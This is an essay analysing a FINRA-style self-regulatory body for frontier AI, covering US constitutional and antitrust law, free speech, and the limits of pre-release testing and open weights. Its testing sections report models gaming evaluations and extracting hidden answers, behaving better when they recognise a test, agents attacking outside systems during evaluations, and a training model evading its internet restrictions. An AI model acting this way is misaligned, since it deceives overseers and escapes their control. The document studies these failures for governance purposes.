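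Whistleblower protection can expose what a company does internally, which neither governors nor rivals can easily see. An employee who reports a skipped test also doesn't have to worry that a competitor will retaliate against the company. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so a whistleblower could find it hard to get another job. A ban on dismissing whistleblowers would therefore need to cover refusals to hire them too, and the body should accept anonymous reports.

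FINRA created a whistleblower office after the Madoff fraud, but people had been warning the authorities about him for years. The analyst Harry Markopolos first took his suspicions to the SEC in 2000. A report is useful only if whoever receives it can understand it and has the power to investigate, so an AI whistleblower office would need engineers as well as lawyers.

The supervisor's most important power is probably the ability to act directly. Thomas would let it enforce the rules against developers itself and punish the SRO for failing to enforce them, as the SEC did in 1996. Even the Cato Institute, which worries about supervisors taking over, accepts that some of the SEC's growing control was justified, because SROs can fine firms and exclude them from the market. The supervisor would need its own testers, or it would learn of a violation only when the SRO chose to report it. It would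 also need to be willing to act, but Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power.

Publishing test results in a standard form would make enforcement less dependent on who is in office. Outsiders could compare developers as Christie and Schultz compared quotes and King and Lenox compared factories. The body would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish which tests each developer ran, when it ran them and whether the model passed.

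## Whether American law allows it

A body that binds companies against their will needs a supervisor for constitutional as well as practical reasons. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency carry out a law, but it may not use government power on its own. A voluntary body such as SAFA doesn't raise this problem, because its members can leave. The first stage of Hassabis's plan doesn't raise it either. Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, calls making participation compulsory the "constitutional hinge".

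### Two coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the coal industry by letting it make some of its own rules. If producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half its miners agreed on maximum hours, every mine had to follow them. Producers owed a tax of 15 per cent on their sales, but those that joined the scheme got nine tenths of it back.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let some coal companies set working hours for their competitors without an official's approval. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies' interests might be opposed to their competitors'. An AI law that let the largest developers set binding release conditions for all the others would have the same defect.

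Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new law against an Arkansas company that objected to the 19.5 per cent tax on producers outside the scheme. The Court noted that the commission set the prices and the producers only assisted it. The case supports letting an AI body draft rules for an agency to approve. It also suggests that Congress could use a tax to make membership compulsory in practice.

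Courts then made little use of the doctrine for decades. *Administrative Law* (2024), a Harvard Law Review comment, describes it as "dead to both academia and the courts" before the brokerage Alpine Securities challenged FINRA. However, racehorse owners and trainers were already relying on it by then.

### Horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private authority in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the Act, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's choice.

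The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). Google specifies only a veto for an AI supervisor, which may therefore be too little power. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that a supervisor must also be able to edit the rules.

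The courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Judge Duncan, 2026). The authority could investigate people, demand records, search property, impose fines and sue, all without asking the FTC. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer. The authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months.

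The FTC could review such penalties afterwards, but Duncan thought that was too late, particularly because many people settle before an appeal. He compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and ticket them, with the police reviewing the fines. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could write rules to control enforcement.

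On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the Court's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) docket. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority completed its response on 28 August, the date on its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). It is unclear whether the Court has acted on the petition since. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold. The Eighth Circuit upheld the Act in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to write a new opinion, which it had not issued as of July.

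Thomas's design would be easier to defend than the racing authority. The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the authority partly because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, and Thomas would give his supervisor the same power. But the court didn't decide whether FINRA's own enforcement is lawful. A developer based in Texas could bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit and argue that a private examiner still can't demand its records without an official's approval.

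The Fifth Circuit also rejected a claim that the authority's directors were unfairly regulating their competitors. The challengers had failed to show at trial that the directors had a financial interest in doing so. Such an interest would be easier to show on an AI board where Google's representative votes on a penalty for OpenAI. Governors should probably sit out cases that involve their competitors, even if independent members have a majority.

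### Expelling a broker

In 2022 FINRA penalised Alpine Securities for breaking its rules and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order and started an expedited case to expel it. On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that expulsion without prior review probably violates the private nondelegation doctrine.

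The ruling was narrow and preliminary, and it left FINRA free to continue the case, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. The court singled out expulsion because being expelled would force Alpine to close its securities business, which a later SEC decision could not undo, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. The vote was 2–1, and other brokers have since brought constitutional challenges in the lower courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). The broker who petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2026 wants it to consider FINRA's fines as well.

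Blocking one AI model is less drastic than expelling a broker, because the developer can keep selling its older models. But if rivals release something new every few weeks, a developer delayed by two months could permanently lose customers, even if it won an appeal. A court might well treat a delay that long, but not one of a few days, like an expulsion.

### A private company that only advises

The Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), is more favourable to private bodies. American telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet service, mainly for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. A private company estimates each quarter how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set what the telephone companies pay. Challengers said the FCC simply accepted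 the private company's figures. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because the company only advised the FCC, which made the decision.

The case suggests how the body in Thomas's plan could update its tests quickly even if a supervisor has to approve every new rule. Under the FCC's procedure, the quarterly figures count as approved if the agency takes no action within 14 days of publishing them. Congress could try the same approach for revised AI tests. It would be safest for technical changes, such as replacing leaked questions, because adding a new ground for blocking models involves more policy judgement than making a quarterly estimate.

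The decision also supports funding the body through a levy. The Court didn't require Congress to put a numerical cap on the telephone charge, so a levy on computing power with the upper and lower limits Thomas proposes should be easier to defend. A court could still object to the formula, as a federal court in Kentucky did in April 2026 when it rejected the racing authority's fees, which depended partly on prize money, as arbitrary. FBT Gibbons reports that the racetrack company Churchill Downs had sued over a bill of roughly $2 million.

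### Powers from safest to most exposed

| Power of the AI body | Legal position | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models that developers submit voluntarily | Little delegation risk | None needed |
| Drafting tests and standards | Safe if an agency controls the final text | The supervisor can approve, reject or rewrite them |
| Proposing a levy | Safe if an agency sets the amount | Congress adds limits, and the supervisor approves the formula |
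| Demanding records or access to a model | Appeals courts disagree | The supervisor signs the demand |
| Imposing a fine | Appeals courts disagree | The fine takes effect after the supervisor approves it |
| Blocking a release | Untested, but very exposed if the body acts alone | The supervisor issues the order |
| Expelling a member | Probably unlawful before agency review | The supervisor reviews the case first |

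The legally safer designs need a supervisor who can act quickly. If the body finds on a Friday that a model due out on Monday can help someone make a biological weapon, an official has to understand the evidence and sign an order over the weekend. The official can agree with the body nearly every time, since the FCC's habit of accepting its adviser's figures didn't make that system unlawful. But CAISI would need far more staff to review the evidence competently.

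### Whether FINRA itself is lawful

The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours free markets, thinks no amount of supervision would make such a body constitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president to nominate senior federal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint less senior officers. FINRA's governors and examiners enforce federal law but are not appointed in any of these ways, so Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. The foundation made the same argument about FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

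The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the racing case because the authority is a private body, so its directors aren't federal officers. The D.C. Circuit didn't decide the question in Alpine's case. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that Congress could escape almost any constitutional limit by giving government power to a private company. This objection is serious, since it is odd for directors to avoid the rules for federal officers just because nobody in government appointed them.

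Kevin Frazier, who wrote the Cato Institute's proposal for several specialised bodies, looks at each power separately. He thinks private bodies can do research, draft standards, test models and carry out audits, but that compelled disclosure, fines and blocked releases need an agency's decision or prompt review. The more coercive a power is, the more he wants politically accountable officials to appoint the people who use it. This concedes part of Morgan's point. Frazier calls the case for relying on private experts serious but incomplete in the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

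Frazier's approach fits the court decisions better, since courts have upheld some private powers and blocked others. Morgan's approach would require a court to dismantle a body that has regulated brokers, under one name or another, since 1939. Congress could meet Morgan's objection by having the president or a department head appoint the AI body's board, as the SEC appoints the board that oversees auditors. But a president can control appointed officials much more easily, and Thomas wants a private board partly to avoid that.

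### What a private board can do about the president

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president dismiss FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The majority held that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court, which covers most of what an AI supervisor would do. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

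Thomas is right that the president couldn't dismiss the governors of a private AI body. But the president could dismiss the supervisor, who must have final authority over the body's decisions. If the governors voted to block a model made by a company the president likes, the president could tell the supervisor to overturn the decision, and replace the supervisor if necessary. The model would then go on sale without the president having to dismiss any governors.

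A supervisor strong enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine therefore gives the president a way to control the body. Thomas also wants only the board to be able to remove its members. But the Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the racing authority partly because the SEC can remove FINRA's directors, so protecting board members from outside removal could make the body harder to defend in court. If a court accepted Morgan's argument and treated the board members as federal officers, they would probably lose that protection anyway.

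A private board could still make political interference slower and easier to see. Its staff would keep their jobs after an election, and they would have recorded the test results before the supervisor intervened. If the law made the supervisor publish reasons for overruling the board, a court could compare those reasons with the results. The Congressional Research Service suggests other checks Congress could put on a commission, such as requiring a supermajority vote. That would make it harder for one party to control the commission, but the commission would also find it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly.

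### Antitrust

A developer acting alone can delay its model for as long as it likes. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree that none of them will release a model until it passes certain tests, they have agreed to limit what they sell and when. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private AI governance.

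Good intentions are not a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Rivals face less legal risk when they agree on how to measure a danger and each decides separately how to respond, but such an agreement is also much less useful for stopping a race between them.

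*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver, who depended on direct wire connections to members of the exchange. The exchange told its members to cut him off, and refused to tell him why or give him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. The exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but that duty didn't excuse a boycott that was imposed without fair procedure and that the SEC had no power to review. An AI body that told cloud providers to refuse service to an outsider would face a similar claim unless a statute protected it.

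The stock exchanges won in 1975, when the Supreme Court held them immune from antitrust liability for fixing brokers' commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over the rates and the SEC had actively reviewed them. An AI body can therefore get some protection if a government agency has power over its rules and actively reviews them, even if the statute doesn't mention antitrust.

Rivals can also misuse the process of writing a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic pipes for electrical wiring wanted a private association to approve them in its model safety code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Although governments relied on the code, the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying, which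 is exempt from antitrust liability.

Developers that sell only closed models could do something similar by voting for a safety test that no open-weight model could pass. They would argue that the test addressed a real danger, and sometimes they would be right. The body would be in a much better legal position if it had published its evidence, let open-weight developers respond and prevented anyone from packing the vote.

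Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty with a narrow exemption. Until it does, the Defense Production Act agreement that Thomas suggests would give the companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they did to carry it out. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement that restricts competition less would not serve the purpose. In 2020 the government used the Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

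An AI agreement under the Act would have to be about national defence, which probably covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but perhaps not every safety concern. Officials would monitor the meetings, and a company that went beyond the agreement would lose its protection.

SAFA has the weakest legal protection, because it has no supervisor, statute or reported agreement under the Act. A 2004 law limits damages against standards organisations that notify the government of their work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. To qualify, SAFA would also need open procedures and a balance of interests, which could be hard to show if three large rivals control it. The companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would object to their plans, but its answer wouldn't stop a competitor from suing.

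### Free speech

A law that requires approval before anyone publishes a model resembles a licence to publish, which American courts almost never allow for ordinary speech. The government's best defence is that it is regulating what the model can do, regardless of any ideas expressed by publishing it.

Courts heard a similar dispute over software in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish some encryption code abroad or online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

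The government could still sometimes stop publication despite this protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. It reasoned that code both expresses ideas and makes a computer do something. The government may restrict what code makes a computer do if it has an important reason and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

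Weights have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, because a programmer can read source code to learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Still, Meta could argue that publishing weights shares knowledge with researchers. No appeals court appears to have decided the question. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but that case did not concern weights.

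An approval rule would probably be easiest to defend for a closed model that a developer sells as a service, if the tests covered only dangerous abilities. The free speech claim is stronger for open weights, because the rule would forbid publication itself. The claim would be stronger still if officials could fail a model for the political views in its output.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide quickly and go to court if it wanted to ban a film. If a court applied the same rule to model weights, the supervisor would have to decide quickly whether to block a release and, if it did, prove its case to a judge soon afterwards.

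## What a test before release can establish

A supervisor who blocks a release may have to defend that decision before a judge, and would need evidence that holds up. FINRA's examiners had an easy case against Harrow Lane, the fictional brokerage, because a rule required the firm to file its offering documents and the records showed that it hadn't. An examiner of frontier AI has very little this firm to rely on. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

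A standard for AI developers could limit what a model can do without extra safeguards, prescribe procedures, or require a written argument that the model is safe.

### Limits on capability

In its *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now rewriting, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave GPT-6 Astra this designation on 1 September 2026, the first for any of the company's models.

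An examiner would want the test results and the conditions behind them, such as which version of the model the developer tested, what tools the model had and how long it could work. A developer could keep the results below a limit by giving the model poor tools or stopping the test early. Crossing the limit triggers safeguards instead of a ban, so someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

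Even an honest tester can get very different results from the same model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same setup. Sol exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

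| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a rule required extra safeguards above 24 hours. Sol would be under the limit by METR's usual method and over it by the other two, and even by the usual method the true figure could be 40 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is a sensible way to reach a judgement, but a company's lawyers could easily challenge it in court.

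OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A broker can't use confidentiality to stop FINRA from bringing a case.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word fragment that actually comes next, and for *n* fragments

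perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three fragments, its perplexity would be 4, the same as for a model guessing at random among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity improves gradually, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them with internal code. A standards body could address this by running every model on the same secret text. It would still need separate tests for dangerous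 skills, because a model's perplexity on ordinary text is a poor measure of what it knows about viruses.

### Procedures and safety cases

Procedural standards are the easiest of these to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. An examiner could ask for the dated reports and find out who approved the launch. But a developer could comply by rushing every test, much as chemical plants could earn certificates without cutting their emissions.

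David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. An examiner who checked only that each launch had a report would have passed all 12, but Robinson says OpenAI rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the industry's culture more than any missing rule.

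A safety case is a developer's documented argument that its model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

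Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, argues that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. Its case depends on three claims:

- its tests covered the relevant skills
- they brought out the model's full ability
- the results will still hold when customers connect the model to other software

The examiner would look for the weakest claim. If each one is 95 per cent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is

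0.95³ ≈ 86 per cent.

Each step looks convincing, but the whole argument has about a one in seven chance of failing.

Alder also chooses which evidence to include, so it could write a case in which every sentence is true but leave out the one test that went badly. The examiner would therefore need access to all of Alder's test records, including those the document doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

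### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. They looked for this awareness in the model's written reasoning, so they would have missed any that it didn't write down. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

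Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks, but never in a test it recognises. The rate a tester would see is

The result is 5 × (1 − 0.206) ≈ 4.0 per cent if the model recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, and 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent.

At the level in the 2025 experiment, the tester would think the system slightly better than it is, but at 90 per cent they would miss most of the problem.

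METR's more recent evaluation of Sol found that the model had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but METR didn't express this as a rate that could be compared with the earlier figures. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that notices open cheating would probably notice worse things too. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional test before deployment can't settle this, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A good result is therefore ambiguous, unlike a broker's missing document.

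OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer could satisfy such a rule by training the model not to mention that it may be in a test. The guidelines offer some protection against this by having developers hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it during training. An examiner would have to check that the developer had done this.

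### Tests that developers can't see

The secret tests Hassabis has in mind would help most with measuring dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions on a biological-risk test could train its model to refuse those questions and little else, which is much harder to do when the questions are secret.

Secret tests do less to reveal how a model behaves, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen. Sol also found test material that METR had meant to keep hidden from it. Keeping a test secret from the developer also depends on where it runs. METR reached Sol through OpenAI's service, and a company that runs the model can in principle record every question. To prevent this, the body would need to run unreleased models on its own secure computers.

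If a dozen developers each submitted a model every six weeks, the body would use the same questions about 26 times between quarterly updates, so it would probably need several sets. It would also need an appeals procedure, since a developer that fails a secret test will want to see the questions. An independent expert could review them in confidence, so the body wouldn't have to discard the test after every dispute.

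### Three incidents before the gate

A test before release can only prevent harm that happens after release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

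Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model, still in training, got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

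OpenAI's own capability thresholds didn't close the gap, because its framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and in July the company had not yet given any model that designation. A rule that applies only above a capability threshold can fail to cover the period in which a developer is still finding out what its model can do.

Tests before release can still be useful. In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without the user's permission (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Comparing a model with its predecessor on the same tests avoids having to set an absolute limit on deception, but it doesn't help if the predecessor was already unsafe. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since Altman said the model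 would not have been good for users. The company would find it harder to cancel a model that was pleasant to use but good at designing weapons.

### Checks on training and internal use

On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The guidelines cover containment, live monitoring and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. Those records would be the closest thing in AI to a broker's books, because an examiner could use them to reconstruct what a model did.

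Some of OpenAI's monitoring rules are also specific enough to audit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An examiner could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a developer under pressure might be tempted to monitor less.

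Timestamps can't show what the monitor missed. OpenAI has tested for this by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. An SRO could collect such cases from all its members and run them against each company's monitors. Developers might tune their monitors to past incidents, so the collection would need cases they hadn't seen.

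The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An outside body could follow the same stages.

| Stage | What an examiner could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Containment, monitoring and who can stop the run | What the finished model will be able to do |
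| During training | Activity records, alerts and tests of unfinished versions | Behaviour that the monitors miss |
| Before internal use | Test results and the systems the model will be able to reach | How it behaves over long tasks with real access |
| Before release | Full tests, safeguards and records from internal use | How customers and attackers will use it |

Companies would probably resist outside checks at so many stages, particularly if each one caused a delay. OpenAI already says its internal requirements slow its releases. Its September guidelines let several senior managers veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, but those managers all work for the company. An SRO could place an examiner inside the developer instead of requiring approval for every decision. The examiner could ask the supervisor to intervene when something looked wrong.

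Amodei's proposals of 30 November would require such embedded evaluators by law, alongside outside testing that could block a release or deployment. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, which gave it evidence about the pace of development that no test of a finished model could have provided. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

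He would also require companies to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. An examiner could check a waiting period by comparing two dates, almost as easily as FINRA's staff found the missing documents at Harrow Lane. But a developer could wait the full 90 days without testing anything, so the rule would also have to specify what work it must finish before the wait ends.

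## Why published weights escape a membership rule

Embedded evaluators and waiting periods only work while a developer keeps its model's weights private. Once the developer publishes them, it has no more control over the model than anyone else with a copy. An SRO controls models through their developers, so it can no longer control the model either.

### After the upload

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, passes the SRO's tests and uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face. Other people start copying the files straight away. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, shows 410,100 downloads of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release on 4 September 2026. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems fetching the same files again, but one copy on another website is enough to keep a model available. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its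 first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. The number of bytes needed is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

The largest open model that Chinese laboratories released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Hugging Face report. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need about 5,600 gigabytes of memory. Compressing it to 4 bits makes it somewhat less accurate but cuts the memory needed to about 1,400 gigabytes, roughly that of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which a small company can rent. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 gigabytes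 at 4 bits and can run on a good gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

Other people also retrain the model for their own purposes, compress it or combine it with other models, and many publish the result. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adapted from Chinese ones. After a few rounds of adaptation, the original model may not be obvious.

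Most of these models matter little, since about 86 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Among models whose size is known, those with over 100 billion parameters account for 1 per cent of downloads. A regulator would therefore need to worry about only a small number of models, but it might not know which ones. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public data about downloads and derivatives. That data won't include a model that somebody retrains on private computers without telling anyone.

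A broker that FINRA expels loses its business because customers, exchanges and clearing houses stop dealing with it. If an SRO expelled a developer that had published its model's weights, every copy of the model would keep working, as it would if the developer went bankrupt. The developer could publish a safer version, but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

### Safeguards that might survive retraining

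Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but retraining can remove that safeguard. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says anyone with the weights can often do this easily. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI adds that a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once its weights are public.

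Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) retested methods whose inventors had reported strong resistance, and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random seed, were enough to defeat them. A safeguard that resists one attacker's settings may fail against another's, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying.

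A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less knowledge to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then trained the filtered models further on biothreat-related text to see whether the knowledge would return. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities.

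Those 300 million tokens are a fairly modest attack in computing terms. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the retraining took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The attack costs about $17 at $2 an hour for a chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $2,500. A serious attacker could afford much more, though finding enough good text on the subject would probably be harder than paying for the chips.

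*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against a person who doesn't know what to look for. The experiment used proxy questions for knowledge about biological weapons, and models far smaller than today's best, so the results don't show how well filtering would work on a frontier model.

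Filters can also miss a lot. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data reduced its models' advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by about a third. Knowledge useful for cyberattacks would be harder still to filter out, because much of it is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks.

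Developers have to filter training data before they train a model. An SRO that first reviewed a model when its developer wanted to publish the weights would be too late to ask for filtering, unless the developer was willing to train the model again.

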